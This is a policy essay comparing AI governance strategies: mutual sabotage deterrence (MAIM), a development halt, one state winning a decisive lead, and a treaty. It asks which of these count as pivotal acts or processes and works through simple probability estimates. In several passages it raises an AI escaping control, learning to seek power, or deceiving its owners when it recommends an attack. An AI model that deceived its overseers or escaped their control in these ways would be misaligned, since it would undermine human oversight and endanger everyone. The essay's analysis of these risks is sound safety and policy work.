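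These ratings favor the halt in one respect, because they assume governments have already set it up, while a standoff could arise without any agreement. Barnett and Scher say the halt is difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". It also faces the same falling chip count. They hope that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow anyone who tried to cheat, and that new ideas would get harder to find, but they leave the question open. So a halt would also postpone the danger, though it could do so for much longer, and it would end the acute risk period if the research it made time for succeeded.

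Mutual deterrence could also merge with a halt to AI development. To keep the threat of sabotage credible, states would have to open their AI projects to one another and keep the means of stopping each other's projects. Barnett and Scher note that this would eventually look like the monitoring and shutdown system they want for a halt.

### Whether states would use the time well

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the extra time as the main attraction of deterrence, because researchers could use it to develop better ways of aligning AI and societies could use it to prepare for AI. Most technical verification methods also need years of work, so even a short delay would help.

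Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the standoff is. Suppose a recursion has a 50 percent chance of going well today, and four more years of research would raise that to 60 percent. If the standoff carries a 3 percent risk of war each year, the chance of avoiding war for four years is about 89 percent, so waiting gives a 53 percent chance of a good result. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, waiting gives only 49 percent. The break-even point is about 4.5 percent a year, or nearly 7 percent if a race would also carry a 10 percent risk of war.

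Estimates of the time needed also differ. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, while Barnett and Scher think the work may take decades. If efficiency triples each year, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 chips today will fit into one ordinary building within three years, and rivals will find it much harder to stop. A standoff of about three years could be enough if Amodei is right, but it would be far too short if the work takes decades, unless a lasting agreement followed.

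AI companies have a mixed record of putting resources into alignment. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept its promise about compute. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work when it delayed its next model. Both companies made these choices while competing for customers, and MAIM would leave that competition in place.

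Governments did use time well in one important case, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the inspections that support it. But the superpowers agreed to that treaty, the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within six years of the Cuban missile crisis, so fear was probably a major reason for them. A calm standoff might give leaders little reason to act.

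Rendall and colleagues think that this has happened with nuclear weapons. Because deterrence has not failed so far, states and societies behave as if it never will, although failure is almost certain given enough time. Even if the risk of nuclear war were only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years would be about 55 percent.

The standoff might even make AI more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that each state would want AI that could defeat a powerful adversary, and training it for that purpose may teach it to seek power. They add that states would train AI to favor their own side anyway, so the extra danger is unclear.

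### How a standoff could end

| Ending | How it could happen | What becomes of the acute risk period |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Rivals accept a joint recursion or a halt | It ends if the recursion goes well, or if a halt lasts until AI is safe to build |
| Breakout | One state completes a recursion before rivals can stop it | It ends only if that state controls its AI and stops everyone else |
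| Spread | Dangerous AI becomes cheap enough for many states or groups | It continues and gets worse |
| War | Sabotage escalates | It is interrupted until the survivors rebuild |
| Escape | Someone loses control of an AI that rivals did not consider worth sabotaging | It ends in catastrophe, or a smaller disaster frightens states into an agreement |

Hendrycks and colleagues want only the first ending, and the falling chip count makes it harder to reach in time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the rivals reach a lasting agreement and a 5 percent chance that the standoff ends in one of the other ways. An agreement then comes first about two times in three. But if the 5 percent doubles every year because dangerous projects become easier to hide, an agreement comes first only about one time in three. Raising the yearly chance of agreement to 20 percent would raise that to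 54 percent. When the 5 percent doubles every year, more than half of the total chance of an agreement falls in the first two years, so a government that put off seeking one would miss the years when it is most likely.

At first, while projects are still large, MAIM should make a breakout the least likely ending. As projects shrink, spread becomes more likely, and the threat of sabotage was not designed to prevent it. If two projects each carried a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 2 percent a year. With 40 such projects, it would be about 33 percent. The nonproliferation part of the strategy is meant to prevent this by keeping chips away from reckless actors, but it would have to block ever smaller numbers of chips.

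War could stop AI development for years, especially if it destroyed Taiwan's advanced chip factories. But the methods for building AI would survive, along with many chips, and states would trust each other less.

### If one side won

A decisive lead seems more certain to end the danger than mutual deterrence, because a dominant state could shut down every other project. Some people expect such a lead to last, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that rivals might be practically unable to catch up, but only "as long as the growth continues". If progress levels off, as Toby Ord expects, they could eventually catch up unless the leader had used its head start to stop them.

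Stopping rivals once would not be enough. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about ten and a half years. If it falls sixfold each year, that would take less than six and a half years. The winner would have to watch foreign governments first, then every company with a server room, and finally anyone with a good computer, including its own citizens. It could instead shut the chip factories and ban research on better algorithms, which would amount to a halt imposed by force. Barnett and Scher ask how little interference in other countries would keep the world stable, and give AI-enabled surveillance as an example. They also ask how a winner could reach a point with no significant yearly risk of extinction, and do not claim to know the answer.

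The winner's own AI would be another danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an AI gives nobody a decisive advantage unless people stay in control of it, and that a rapid recursion makes losing control more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive lead as a change from anarchy among states to a hierarchy, and warn that an escaped superintelligence might end up at the top. Even if the first superintelligence were safe, a later one might not be. If a winner kept developing AI at a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 39 percent.

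The winner's domestic politics would also affect how long its policy lasted. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended after four years because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could also end because a new president stopped enforcing it. A winner could prevent that by putting its control beyond the reach of elections. That would make the peace more durable, but it is also the outcome Barnett and Scher have in mind when they rate the risk of permanent bad government under a national project as high.

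## Are these strategies pivotal acts, pivotal processes or something between?

Either a decisive lead or a mutual sabotage threat can leave someone able to build a catastrophic AI later, which counts against calling it a pivotal act. But writers on pivotal acts also care about who acts, by what means and with whose agreement, and the two strategies differ greatly on those points.

### A test with five questions

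The original texts by Yudkowsky and Critch suggest five questions.

1. **Does one actor do it, or many?** In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch objects to getting the whole change from "a single agent-like entity", such as one person, institution or AI system.
2. **Is there a single decisive move?** A pivotal process can happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once.
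3. **Does it need powerful AI?** According to the explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*, Yudkowsky meant an act that uses powerful AI. People who attacked one AI laboratory might perform a pivotal act in the everyday sense, but not in his.
4. **Does it remove the danger or hold it off?** Yudkowsky's definition requires a benefit that still matters a billion years later.
5. **Do the people affected agree to it?** Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) is mainly about acts that violate other people's property, or threaten to. It first called for "legitimate" regulation. When a reader complained that the word blurred several claims together, Critch changed the text to favor "a broader base of consensual actors".

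A strategy's effect on the danger determines whether it is pivotal, and the number of actors and moves determines whether it is an act or a process. Agreement is not part of Yudkowsky's definition, since his fifty fast researchers would not force anyone to do anything, but it matters for Critch's objections.

A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* prefers to drop the term because it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and makes people look for heroic ones. Answering the questions separately avoids some of these problems, because a strategy can then resemble a pivotal act in some ways and not in others.

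| | Winning a decisive lead | Using the lead to forbid rival projects | One maiming attack | A standing MAIM regime | A jointly supervised recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor or many? | One state | One state | One state | Many, each able to act alone | Many, acting together |
| A single decisive move? | No, years of work | One decision, then constant enforcement | One move, rarely decisive | No | Many steps toward one superintelligence |
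| Powerful AI needed? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Danger removed or held off? | Neither | Removed if enforcement lasts and the winner controls its own AI | Held off briefly | Held off, perhaps for years | Removed if it goes well |
| Do those affected agree? | No | No | No | Not required | Only the supervising states |
| Closest match | Neither | Pivotal act | Neither | Between the two | Pivotal process |

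### The verdicts and the best case against each

Winning a lead is not pivotal, because other projects keep running. The best contrary argument comes from a commenter under Critch's post, who asked why a safe leader would need to stop anyone. It could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. This might make the world safe without forbidding any project, but the result would come from how the leader used its position. The commenter also conceded that safety work might slow the leader until less cautious projects overtook it.

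**Forbidding rival projects** fits the pivotal act closely. Critch criticized a plan for one developer to use safe AGI to shut down all other projects by force, and here a government does the same. The fit is weakest on the single decisive move, because a ban needs lasting enforcement. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the falling cost of copying an AI capability steadily increases the number of actors with a reason to acquire it. A critic could therefore say that the winner would be governing the world, not performing a single act. But Yudkowsky's stock example of burning all GPUs has the same weakness, since factories could replace them.

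A single maiming attack usually costs its target weeks or months, which is too short a delay to settle the outcome. An attack on chip factories would be the best counterexample. Critch met people at conferences who said, sometimes as a joke, that a laboratory should melt every chip factory as soon as it had AGI. A government could destroy the most advanced factories with ordinary missiles, because most of them are in Taiwan. That might delay AI for years, and some people would call it a pivotal act in the everyday sense of the term. But the world would keep the chips it already had, and the attack would probably start a war.

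A standing MAIM regime looks like a pivotal process because it involves many states and no decisive move. In Critch's example of a process, though, states and companies each build part of something they all want. Under MAIM, each state acts for its own safety and can sabotage a project without anyone's permission, which makes mistaken sabotage more likely. If five states are watching a harmless project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous, the chance that at least one of them sabotages it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent.

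MAIM's methods also resemble those of a pivotal act. Critch lists four ways a laboratory might forcibly stop its competitors: hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them, and showing what it could do to them unless they shut down. MAIM uses all of these except the media campaigns.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer the best argument for calling MAIM a pivotal process. They describe deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation", in which states build the means to watch and stop one another, which agreements can then rely on. If the standoff led to inspections, then a joint recursion, and then a safe superintelligence, the whole sequence would be a pivotal process, with MAIM as its first stage. If no agreement followed, MAIM would only have bought time.

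The **jointly supervised recursion** that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for is the closest match to a pivotal process, because several governments would set its pace and negotiate over the benefits. A strong objection is that one project would still produce one superintelligence, which resembles a pivotal act carried out jointly. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that there may be only one chance to get a recursion right. Whether the project remained a process would depend on whether each government could in practice stop it at each stage.

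Most countries would have no seat on the committee but would share the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want that risk to be close to the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He would accept a three-in-a-million chance. With about 8 billion people alive, a recursion with that chance of killing everyone would mean roughly 24,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million if the chance were 1 percent.

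### What changes when the actor is a state

A laboratory that broke into its competitors' computers would be committing a crime, but a government can close projects in its own country by law. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments could stop much of the most advanced AI work without attacking anybody. If they did so together, it would be a pivotal process, at least for as long as they kept it up and other countries did not take over the work.

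A government has no such authority abroad. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes it. Lawyers disagree about whether corrupting a training run counts as force, but bombing a data center clearly does.

A commenter on Critch's post about pivotal processes found a similar problem in the proposed network of pulse devices. The commenter thought these devices would in practice be missiles, and asked what would happen if a network in the United States detected a runaway AI in China or Russia. The network might fire into a country that had never accepted the plan, perhaps because of a false alarm.

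A government that tried to forbid Chinese, Russian or American projects would also risk nuclear retaliation unless it had a strategic monopoly, which is unlikely for the reasons James Fearon gives. Without one, it could still forbid projects in weaker countries, but its most capable rivals would continue theirs.

The same governments deal with one another year after year, so a state that attacks a rival's project can expect to suffer for it later. Suppose sabotage would gain a state 1 unit now but lose it 0.3 units in every later year, because its rival would stop showing restraint too. If each year is worth 0.9 times the one before, the later losses are worth 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, and restraint is the better choice. If there is also a 40 percent chance each year that someone wins for good and the contest ends, each year is worth only 0.54 times the one before, the losses shrink to about 0.35,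 and sabotage is the better choice. Repeated dealings therefore restrain states least when they think superintelligence is close.

### Which of Critch's objections survive

Critch objected to AI developers planning a pivotal act. Governments have different staff, powers and enemies, so some of his objections apply to them better than others.

Critch worries that a plan to shut down competitors makes them hurry. This applies fully to a national lead, since governments can respond to fear with weapons as well as faster research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible outcomes of an American superintelligence project. In one, the project outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but never produces a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The United States would have frightened its rival as much as if it had planned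 a pivotal act, without gaining the power to carry one out.

The objection is weaker against MAIM, because a state can avoid sabotage by giving up its bid for dominance, whereas the laboratory Critch describes would shut down everyone. But that difference matters only if states know what would provoke an attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state might then hurry to achieve dominance before its rivals could strike.

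Critch expected other institutions to stop cooperating with a laboratory that planned to shut them down. A government that sought a decisive AI lead could likewise lose the help it needed to get one. American developers rely on chips from Taiwan, the factories there rely on Dutch machines, and even allies would have reason to fear an escaped AI.

Critch thought a laboratory would struggle to recruit people for a plan as hostile as a pivotal act and to keep their trust as it grew. This objection mostly doesn't apply to governments, because their armed forces and intelligence agencies already train and supervise people for sabotage. It still applies to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large fraction of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Officials would have to exclude researchers they needed or rely on ones they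 suspected.

Of Critch's objections, the one about rash use probably holds up best. A team that suddenly had a powerful new technology would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. A state only months ahead would know that its advantage might not last, and Burdette and Demelash found that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Critch thought it was dangerous to have an AGI carry out, or even recommend, a huge attack on other people's property, because the AGI might be deceiving its owners. A state that used its lead to forbid rival projects would run this risk, since it would need powerful AI to succeed. Under MAIM, states can avoid the risk by using missiles or human hackers for sabotage, but this advantage will shrink as AI takes over more of the hacking.

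All these objections rested on Critch's claim that a laboratory with AGI could turn to outside regulators instead of acting alone. One reader replied that people who plan pivotal acts don't expect outsiders to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Governments are the outsiders Critch hoped to convince, so giving them the decision meets part of the objection. But a government that wants to regulate the whole world has no higher authority to turn to, so it has to persuade or coerce other governments.

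A longer reply on the EA Forum copy of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes two meanings of "safer": less likely to cause a disaster, and less likely to be followed by one. The reply's example is the American ban on some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but led to much more harm from the lack of testing.

Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects raises the same issue. Such a promise makes either government less likely to start a war over AI, but it could also remove the last means of stopping a disaster if one of them is about to lose control of a superintelligence. Supporters of the promise and supporters of sabotage both need to show that their policy is safer with respect to both war and loss of control.

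### Coercion or self-defense

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. They consider threats of sabotage proportionate because a state with complete power might escape the nuclear deterrence that now protects everyone else. They also suggest that other states could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war.

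The two descriptions are compatible. A state that defends itself often acts alone, and it uses force to make another state do something. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that deterrence may pressure reluctant states into agreements. So Rehman and colleagues describe the threat correctly, but whether the danger justifies it is still in dispute.

Lawyers usually ask whether an act of self-defense was necessary and proportionate, and whether an attack was imminent. A cyberattack that disables one project and kills nobody has a strong claim to being proportionate. Necessity is harder to show while a state can still negotiate or catch up. Imminence is the hardest to show, because Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence.

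Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 shows how other governments may judge a claim of self-defense against a future threat. Israel said it was defending itself against a future bomb. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor. Iraq then secretly expanded its weapons program. Many people later came to think Israel had been right, but its argument persuaded almost no government at the time.

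Hendrycks and Khoja's better argument is based on the risk of losing control of the AI, which exists even if the racing state does not want to dominate anyone. A country that builds an AI that might kill everybody endangers people in every other country without asking them, so its project is as unilateral as the sabotage that stops it. This argument requires rivals to have good evidence that the AI is dangerous, but they do not have to guess the other government's intentions.

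Some of the case for MAIM goes beyond self-defense. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents describe it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. A state that threatens others to stay ahead of them is doing more than defending itself. The claim of self-defense is most convincing when the state making the threat accepts the same limit on its own projects, and weakest when it keeps racing while protecting those projects with strong defenses.

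Threats against other targets are even harder to justify. MIRI considers whether a state could threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI to force its rival to accept inspections. It calls this a sort of blackmail that states have reason to resist, although the state making the threat might have no better option short of war.

### What a treaty would add

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in TIME also relied on force. He wanted an international moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and a limit on compute that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement broke the limit, he wanted members to be ready to bomb the data center. He was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

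The missiles would be the same as under MAIM, but the treaty would change several things around them.

- The states making the threat would obey the rule themselves, which answers much of the charge of coercion.
- Everyone would know the rule in advance. A limit on the size of training runs is also easier to check than a line drawn at recursion.
- Members could decide together whether someone had broken it.

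Requiring a joint decision would greatly reduce mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, five states that could each act alone had a 41 percent chance of sabotaging a harmless project. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall below 1 percent. If each state also recognized a dangerous project 80 percent of the time, the group would act against one 94 percent of the time under the three-vote rule, compared with nearly 100 percent if any state could act alone.

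These figures depend on states judging independently and honestly. If they all relied on the same mistaken intelligence report, voting would help much less. If two of the five always protected the accused state, the other three would all have to agree, and the chance of stopping a dangerous project would fall to 51 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and states would break a treaty that nobody could verify or enforce. Yudkowsky's version of a moratorium includes the enforcement they say is missing. Their main remaining disagreement is whether the rule or the threat of force should come first.

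On the five-question test, the treaty is closer to a pivotal process than MAIM is, because many states would act together under a rule they had chosen. It would not need powerful AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no weak AI could stop every other developer, but he was writing about what a laboratory could do. A commenter under Critch's first post suggested that political and technical ability can partly substitute for each other. Governments that agreed to act together would have far more political ability than any laboratory, so they would need much less from AI.

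Treaties generally bind only the states that join them, so a country that stayed out would not have agreed to the treaty's ban, and it could call an airstrike on its data center aggression just as it could under MAIM. If the country were small and both the United States and China had joined, the members could probably enforce the ban without a major war. If either of those two stayed out, the members would be threatening to bomb a nuclear power.
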